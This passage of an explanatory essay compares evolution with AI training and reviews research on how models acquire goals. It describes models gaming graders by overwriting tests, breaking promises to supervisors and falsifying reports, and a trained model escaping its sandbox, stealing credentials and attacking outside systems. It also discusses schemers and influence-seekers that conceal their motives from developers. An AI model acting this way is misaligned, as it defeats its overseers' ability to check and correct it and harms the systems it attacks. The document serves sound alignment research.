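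A second level may also return when a model learns during use. Many models now write long chains of thought before they answer, and what a model works out there could change what it does next without changing its weights. Defenders of Pope's view reply that training can respond to what a chain of thought contains, whereas selection could not respond to what a person saw or thought. A model also starts each chain with everything it learned in training, while a baby starts with none of its parents' learning. Both differences would shrink in a system that kept learning for months after its developers had finished testing it. Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep learning like this, as people do when they revise what they know in the middle of a conversation.

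### When the concept comes first

If the obstacle was a missing concept, language models start from a better position, because they already have many concepts before fine-tuning begins. To predict what a kind person in a novel will say next, for example, a model needs some representation of kindness.

A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked in 2025 why this did not undermine the book's main analogy, since a pretrained model already contains something like "human values". Pope had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. The *Selective breeding* essay adds that Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, gives anyone who asks an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness.

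Gradient descent also avoids the access problem that genes have with learned concepts. Developers don't need to know where a model stores its concept of kindness, because training adjusts each weight according to how much it affected the output. If the concept was active and helped produce a high-scoring answer, training strengthens its connections to that answer, wherever they are. Connections from inactive concepts hardly change.

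One defender of the missing-concept view infers from it that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the context in the prompt. If developers train a model on approved answers without any context, they may only make rude words less likely. If the prompt leads the model to imitate an AI assistant from science fiction, training strengthens the imitation. If the prompt sets up a conversation with a very kind person, and the approved answer is something that person might well have said, the model's concept of kindness probably helps to produce the answer, so training could strengthen kindness itself.

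The order of training also matters, because a clever model with some other aim could work out which answers its developers want and give them for its own reasons. Fine-tuning would then strengthen that reasoning. The defender would therefore instil kindness early, while the model is too limited to reason this way, and teach it mathematics and other difficult skills afterwards. It would then solve problems because it wanted to help, so each success would strengthen that wish. This last step seems optimistic. Training in mathematics rewards correct answers whatever the motive, so any motive that produced slightly more of them would gradually grow stronger relative to the wish to help.

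The usual objection is that knowing about something does not make anyone care about it. Another reader told the questioner that people who know about inclusive fitness still want ice cream. The questioner replied that he had never claimed otherwise. He had claimed that evolution could have made people want fitness if their brains had always contained the concept. That is a fair answer, since a biology student learns about fitness only after her desires have formed. It is less convincing as a general rule, because ancestral people knew what grandchildren were and selection still did not make grandchildren their overriding aim.

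A pretrained model also has concepts of cruelty, flattery and revenge. The *Selective breeding* essay accepts that a model could memorise a code of ethics word for word and still imitate a character who ignores it. The essay argues for optimism because fine-tuning visibly connects some concepts to behaviour. For example, a model that recognises an irrational belief in a distressed user will often question it gently. Sometimes the model endorses the delusion instead, which the essay attributes to training that also aims to make users enjoy the conversation, a conflicting goal.

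That failure illustrates a more serious objection, that training may strengthen a near-copy of kindness instead of kindness itself. "The user would call this kind if asked" fits almost every example that kindness fits, and it may be simpler for a network to represent. Suppose a user wants to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. A kind adviser might warn him, but he may give a higher rating to one who encourages him. Critics think training is more likely to strengthen a near-copy because there are many of them and only one kindness. The model's behaviour would then differ more from kindness as the model became more capable and had more ways to satisfy the copy.

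The defender proposes a different target, corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to let its developers correct it or switch it off. Approximate corrigibility might be good enough. A roughly corrigible model might predict that more power would make it more helpful, but leave the decision to its developers because seizing power would not be corrigible. A roughly kind model lacks this reason to defer. The critic doubts that rough corrigibility is enough, because a model that improves its own intelligence has to preserve the trait through every change, and its proposals may become too complicated for people to check. The defender's argument is strongest before models start changing themselves, which is also when developers can most easily correct mistakes.

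### Proxies in new conditions

If humans fail to maximise fitness because their environment shifted, then even an exact understanding of what its developers meant would do little to stop a model from pursuing something that merely accompanied it in training. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, expects trained minds to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". People, for example, came to want ice cream, and to want it frozen rather than melted, instead of wanting whatever food they believed would serve their fitness.

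Pope denies that the human case is an example of this. When developers release a model, the same trained network receives new inputs. But a Pleistocene forager and a modern city dweller are different people whose brains learned in different surroundings, so he counts them as two training runs. The city dweller likes ice cream because she ate some and her brain rewarded her for it. Selection could not penalise a liking for ice cream because our ancestors had none, whereas developers can penalise bad behaviour when a model shows it.

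He is right about the learned taste for ice cream, but the inborn liking for sugar and fat evolved in one environment and now operates in another. Reward models raise a similar problem. A reward model learns from people's ratings of answers from an earlier version of the language model. As training changes those answers, the reward model has to score kinds of answer that its raters never saw. Developers can collect new ratings, but only for behaviour that somebody notices. They also cannot safely run the most important test, which is to give a powerful model a real chance to take control.

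The *Selective breeding* essay uses dogs to show that proxies can work well. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the traits they favour and the surroundings in which animals display them. Over some ten thousand years, dogs have evolved lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong oxytocin response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, even though the dog genome contains no concept of a good companion. The dogs' proxies work as long as people remain the best owners available, but dogs with superhuman intelligence, the essay suggests, might replace people with more devoted owners.

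### Motives that score alike

The explanation from weak selection has a close counterpart in training, which cannot separate two motives that always earn the same score. A small model shows why. Suppose that an answer should have a strength of 1, and that two concepts contribute to it: kindness, with weight *k*, and the user's approval, with weight *a*. When both apply, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount:

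change in each weight = 0.1 × (1 − *k* − *a*).

If *k* starts at 0.6 and *a* at 0.1, they settle at 0.75 and 0.25. If they start the other way round, they settle at 0.25 and 0.75. Training removes the error but doesn't change the gap between *k* and *a* left by pretraining. The two models give identical answers on every training example, although one mostly follows kindness and the other mostly follows approval.

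Now suppose that in one example in 100 the kind answer would not please the user, but the graders still give it full marks. Only kindness contributes in such an example, so *k* moves a tenth of the way towards 1, and the ordinary examples that follow undo half of that gain. *k* then covers half the distance from 0.75 to 1 after about 14 of these special examples, or 1,400 examples in total. By comparison, a gene variant with a slight advantage takes thousands of generations to spread.

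Gradient descent is faster than selection partly because it gets more feedback. Selection responds to one result per life, the number of offspring, while gradient descent adjusts every weight many thousands of times. A commenter in *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* estimated that selection takes at least 10,000 to 100,000 times as long in calendar time. Training could therefore act on differences that are too slight for selection.

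But training strengthens whichever motive the graders reward. If they prefer a pleasing answer that kindness would rule out, training strengthens the desire for approval in the same way. Dense feedback reduces the problem of weak selection only to the extent that developers can find cases where the two motives conflict and grade them correctly.

### Reward-seeking

A less welcome implication of the missing-concept view is that training could favour the aim of scoring well over kindness. Pretraining text describes examinations, software tests, reward models and AI companies' methods, so a model learns the concept of a high score as well as the concept of kindness. Kindness conflicts with the score whenever graders make a mistake, while the aim of scoring well never does. If "what will score well" replaces approval in the small model, even one mistake in 100 examples steadily moves weight towards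 scoring well.

Ancestral people could not plan around genetic fitness, so it failed the first of the four conditions for selection to build a desire. A training score can meet close counterparts of all four. A model can represent the score and plan for it, and the result arrives at the end of the task instead of two generations later. Gradient descent then strengthens the weights that contributed to a high score. If training can instil kindness more easily in a model that already has the concept, the same should be true of reward-seeking, the pursuit of a high score for its own sake.

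The *Selective breeding* essay argues against this conclusion. It compares maximising reward with maximising genetic fitness and argues that training usually produces neither. Dogs adapted to the homes people gave them, and models likewise learn behaviour that suited particular tasks, without acquiring a general wish for reward. This describes a PacMan-playing program that has no concept of reward well, but it is less safe to assume of a language model that can explain how reinforcement learning works.

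In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which predicts a trained system's motives from the patterns of thought that cause themselves to survive training. Mallen's later restatement, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three families of motives.

| Family | What it aims at | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
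| Fitness-seekers, including reward-seekers | Having influence once the model is in use, or something close to that, such as reward | A fitness maximiser |
| Schemers | Long-term power for some other purpose, with good scores as a means | A king who wants heirs only to keep his lands |
| Kludges | A mixture of proxies that worked in training, such as flattering users | An adaptation executer |

The best performers in all three families would behave alike in training, so developers cannot tell from the scores which kind of model they have. For instance, a model may alter a program so that it passes its tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. If the model is a kludge and this is one of its habits, it will probably repeat familiar tricks. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ones, and might eventually try to take over the scoring system.

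Mallen concedes that the model leaves out how an AI system may change its aims by reflecting on them, and he thinks such reflection could be the main influence on those aims. He also notes that much of human motivation comes from culture, and he expects the same of AI systems once they have better memory and can communicate with one another.

Training may favour a fitness-seeker over a kludge or a schemer. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that when one aim applies to every task, training on each task strengthens it. A schemer's aim also applies to every task, but the schemer has to keep reasoning that a good score is useful only for its long-term plan. Training never requires that extra reasoning, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

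One commenter replied that an aim can be simple to state and still save the network very little capacity. A model that aims to "do well on tests" must still know how to write a program, so it needs nearly the same skills as a kludge. Similarly, wanting fitness would not have shown a hunter-gatherer how much food to give her brother. The reply is weaker for a model that often faces unfamiliar tasks, because its old habits may not fit them and a general aim of finding out what the grader wants could then help.

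Reward-seekers can also differ in what they count as reward. One kind wants a high score for the current episode, the series of actions that share a score. Strictly speaking, basic reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to its return,

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where the *r*'s are the rewards that follow the action and *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later ones less weight. Another kind of model might therefore care only about the return on its present action. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, so during training these two would behave in the same way.

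Redwood Research's wider family includes influence-seekers, which aim to remain part of the model that developers deploy. An influence-seeker would give up reward now to avoid being removed later, much as a fitness maximiser might have fewer children to get more grandchildren. This makes it harder to detect than a reward-seeker. Developers could honestly offer a model full control of its own reward inside a sealed-off computer. A reward-seeker that believed them should accept, even if they would then refuse to release it, but an influence-seeker would decline. Redwood Research fears that developers who keep training against the misconduct they notice will end up with models whose motives they cannot detect.

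Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, judge that AIs are most likely to seek reward within the current episode, because reinforcement learning favours those that do. They think it moderately likely that models will instead protect goals that extend beyond the episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that the misconduct of current models still appears somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

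Developers may be able to make good motives more likely to survive training. In a method called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting flaws in the scoring is acceptable for this task. A well-meaning model can then exploit those flaws and score as highly as a reward-seeking model, so training is less likely to turn it into one.

### Should the comparison with evolution go?

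Some critics would drop the comparison altogether. One points out that evolution has no goals, so people cannot have failed to adopt them. The same critic argues that selection produces a type of organism, while training produces one particular network. To imitate evolution, developers would have to choose only a network's general design and settings, then hope that every copy learned the right values whatever it experienced, and nobody tries to make a safe model that way. The critic's main objection is that researchers no longer need the analogy. It may have been among the best evidence available in 2005, but researchers can now train a model and examine it, and even a mediocre experiment is more informative than a comparison with a different process.

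The critic accepts the weak conclusion that selecting things for meeting some criterion can produce things with other goals. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say that this was always the main point. A low loss shows that a network performs well without showing how, so nobody can infer from the loss alone what the network will do in new conditions. On this view, evolution is one example of the problem, and the argument would stand without it. They add that gradient descent, like evolution, has no goals, and that what matters is whether the people who start it get what they wanted.

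This defence is sound, but it falls far short of showing that training will fail. One speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, makes the stronger claim that the goals of the first highly capable AI will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. The other speaker, Simplicia, replies that developers routinely succeed in training networks for very specific tasks. Their success is evidence against "no resemblance", but it only shows how the networks behave, and a kludge or a reward-seeker could behave the same way.

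Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to biology. Replying to a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he wrote that evolution mostly designed a procedure for learning during life. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tooby and Cosmides, give learning during life a smaller role, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that view. If more of human motivation is inborn, selection shaped it more directly, and evolution is a better analogy for AI training.

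## What do experiments on trained models show about having a concept and having a goal?

To test the missing-concept explanation cleanly, researchers would train two copies of a model in the same way, one with the relevant concept and one without it, and then put both in situations where the intended goal and its proxies call for different actions. Two kinds of experiment come close to this. In some, researchers change what a model reads and compare how it behaves afterwards. In others, they take models that already have the concept and change what training rewards. Both kinds followed work on much simpler agents, which started training with no concepts.

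### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in every training level it lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

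*CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment. An agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the screen and only ran and jumped to the right collected it 55.5 per cent of the time. The agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could account for the difference.

The agents probably ignored the coin because running right and getting the coin always earned the same score in the original levels, not because they had never seen a coin before training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. The networks learned to pursue the coin once doing so made a difference to their score, so the original failure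 is closer to weak selection than to a missing concept.

Some agents also kept relying on proxies that had become unreliable. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese placed somewhere in a region near the top right corner. The mouse kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large. In another game, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

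### Changing what a model has read

Language models begin fine-tuning with far more concepts than these agents ever had. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it later behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. For two others, they left the text unfiltered and added invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems in these documents misbehaved for one model and behaved well for the other.

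They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before fine-tuning.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
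|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Of these conditions, removing the discussion of AI comes closest to withholding a concept, though the filtered model kept some basic knowledge of AI. It behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, but much worse than the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the best-behaved model had been exposed to the idea of misbehaviour many times.

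The differences partly survived fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on text about good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about misbehaviour became better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it, which would fit the view that training works better on concepts the model already has.

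A model's choice between two written options shows what it expects an AI assistant to do, which may differ from what it would pursue during a long task. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a method that developers of the strongest models rely on.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (preliminary work at Anthropic, 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues separated the concept of reward hacking from claims about whether Claude acts on it. They wrote two sets of documents that mentioned reward hacking and related ideas at similar rates. One set described Claude as driven to maximise reward, while the other described it as following users' intentions and never hacking. Neither set contained examples of a hack.

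In the largest model tested, reward hacking rose from a baseline of 4.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent after training on the first set of documents, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the second. Both sets supplied the concept, so its presence alone can't explain why hacking moved in opposite directions. Both also increased the share of responses in which the model reasoned about reward, from 0.5 per cent to 7.3 per cent after the first set and to 2.2 per cent after the second. The second set may have had this effect because some of its documents described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

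Realistic fine-tuning then removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, and left only small differences in the rest. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after fine-tuning and trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those earlier trained on documents about a reward-maximising Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often. The documents therefore seem to have influenced which motive later training strengthened. However, they ran to as many as 150 million tokens, far more text on this one subject than a model would normally encounter in training.

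### From knowing about the grader to serving it

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested how far the concept of a grader controlled the behaviour of models that already had it. If a model's goal is a high score, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that gave the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They cite earlier work in which Samuel Marks and others taught a model what reward models supposedly prefer and found that it came to behave accordingly.

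Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader gave misleading results. For example, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes may similarly infer that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore taught one copy of the model that the grader and another party had opposite preferences, and taught the other copy the same thing with the preferences swapped.

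The experiments mainly used checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using that tool.

| Belief given to the model | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
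|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

We can compare the checkpoints using odds, the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. For the late checkpoint, swapping the beliefs multiplies the odds by

(0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68.

It roughly doubles them for the early one. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

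The early checkpoint already had the concept. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, both checkpoints discussed graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts. Further training seems to have given the concept more influence over the model's behaviour. The change was also specific to graders. Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the training run. The grader's influence grew relative to that of users, leadership and European law, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little.

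This is the best evidence so far that training can turn an available concept into something like a goal. But it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure how closely "the grader" in their documents has to match whatever the model itself represents. They also count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Fable 5, which they cite, support their reading. Researchers altered the network's activity to work against its representation of a grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did.

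In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case by training Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus, on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It attacked one outside system after describing that system as real. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, but the model appeared well behaved wherever there was no clear grader or misconduct would not earn reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself.

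Score-directed behaviour also persists in capable models that nobody trained for such a study. METR (2026) estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

### Giving the hack a different meaning

If training strengthens whatever concept is active when a model earns its reward, changing how the model understands a hack should change what it learns from hacking. Inoculation prompting tests this by requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked, in one case, for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In four settings, models trained with such requests showed less of the unwanted behaviour once the requests were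 removed, without losing much of the intended skill. Requests that produced more of the behaviour before training also reduced it more afterwards.

Teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable doesn't have the same effect as saying so in its training prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models trained on documents that said reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. These models stated this belief when asked directly and defended it in debate, but learning to hack still made them misbehave more widely. Models whose training prompts presented the hack as acceptable were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack. The belief was available in both cases, but the prompt ensured it was active while the model was hacking. This supports the defender's point in the previous section that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the context.

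Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, went further and gave the model a new concept. They froze the network and taught it one invented word, using about a thousand pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they showed a bad trait. They then put the word at the start of the bad examples in fine-tuning and removed it before the model's release. In a Qwen model trained on text about reward hacks, the word reduced an average score for gaming the task from 0.78 to 0.15. An ordinary English prompt reduced it to 0.17, but users can type that prompt and bring back some of the misconduct. After training on reckless sports advice, typing the English prompt made 32 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.1 per cent when the model had been trained with the invented word instead.

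The invented word's meaning mattered. When Africa and Holmes skipped teaching it, text that merely looked like the word could revive the trait. They also cite an earlier finding that meaningless inoculation prompts don't work very well. But the method failed on sycophancy. The Qwen model endorsed a user's wrong answer 30 per cent of the time without protection, 27 per cent with the invented word and 18 per cent with an English prompt. Other researchers attribute part of inoculation's benefit to having any fixed prompt in training, whatever it means. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the bad behaviour behind the word instead of removing it.

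The evidence on wider misconduct is less consistent. In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, models that learned to hack coding tasks also turned to sabotage and deception, and framing the hack as permitted largely prevented this. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using openly available models of up to 120 billion weights. These models learned to hack consistently, but wider misconduct appeared in only some tests. On average, misconduct was highest when the prompt invited the model to hack, the opposite of what Anthropic reported, but the error bars are too wide to conclude much from this.

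### Rules that models know and still break

A model can also have a concept, be trained to act on it, and still stop doing so when later training rewards conflicting behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They included some arbitrary rules, such as favouring American companies, to check that the model had learned the constitution. The trained models almost always followed these arbitrary rules.

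The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests, up from 8 per cent, and the models with a constitution did so for 60 per cent. After 120 steps, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers almost as often as the original. Even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts, their rate reached 65 per cent.

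The rule against harm seems to have done little to slow this process, since the process slowed about as much in a model taught the constitution without that rule. But the models had retained their rules, and 92 per cent of their harmful answers included reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. In one case, the reason given was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

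Rewarding models for cheating on programming tasks had a similar result. On problems with no honest solution, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models with a constitution also learned to hack. But the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, so the rule against gaming evaluations kept some influence on tasks the new rewards did not cover.

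Khursheed and colleagues' experiment is a harsh test because they deliberately and often rewarded the wrong behaviour. Ordinary training can also weaken what a model learned from documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several studies that tried to instil values with documents before fine-tuning. The effects lasted through reinforcement learning in some studies, but largely disappeared in others when developers trained the model to reason.

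### A goal or a habit?

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a model that seeks reward from one that has only learned a trick. Two small Qwen models were trained with a prompt that described a loophole. They exploited the loophole nearly every time with the prompt and almost never without it. A habit triggered by the prompt explains this well, but so does a wish to do what the prompt seems to invite.

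Højmark and colleagues' method can sometimes distinguish a fixed trick from a general motive to satisfy the grader, because a fixed trick should not change with beliefs about the grader's unrelated preferences. They tested two models that another group had trained to cheat by editing test files. The documents they added described only which coding style the grader preferred and did not mention this trick. In gpt-oss-120b, cheating practice raised the effect of those beliefs on its coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points, which suggests a general motive. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points, so that model may mostly have learned the trick. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader, which may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

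Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no grader, which fits either account, since a reward-seeker would have nothing to pursue and a habit tied to graded tasks would not be triggered. Its attacks are harder to explain as a habit, because stealing credentials, moving between computers and searching for an answer key took many steps that had to suit the situation. But the model could have been seeking a high score, the grader's approval or success at the task, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

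Tests become less reliable when a model recognises them. Højmark and colleagues used documents to change models' beliefs partly because stating the grader's preference in a prompt can reveal the test. When they stated it in a prompt to GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code that the user wanted. Another model also sided with the user, and its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.
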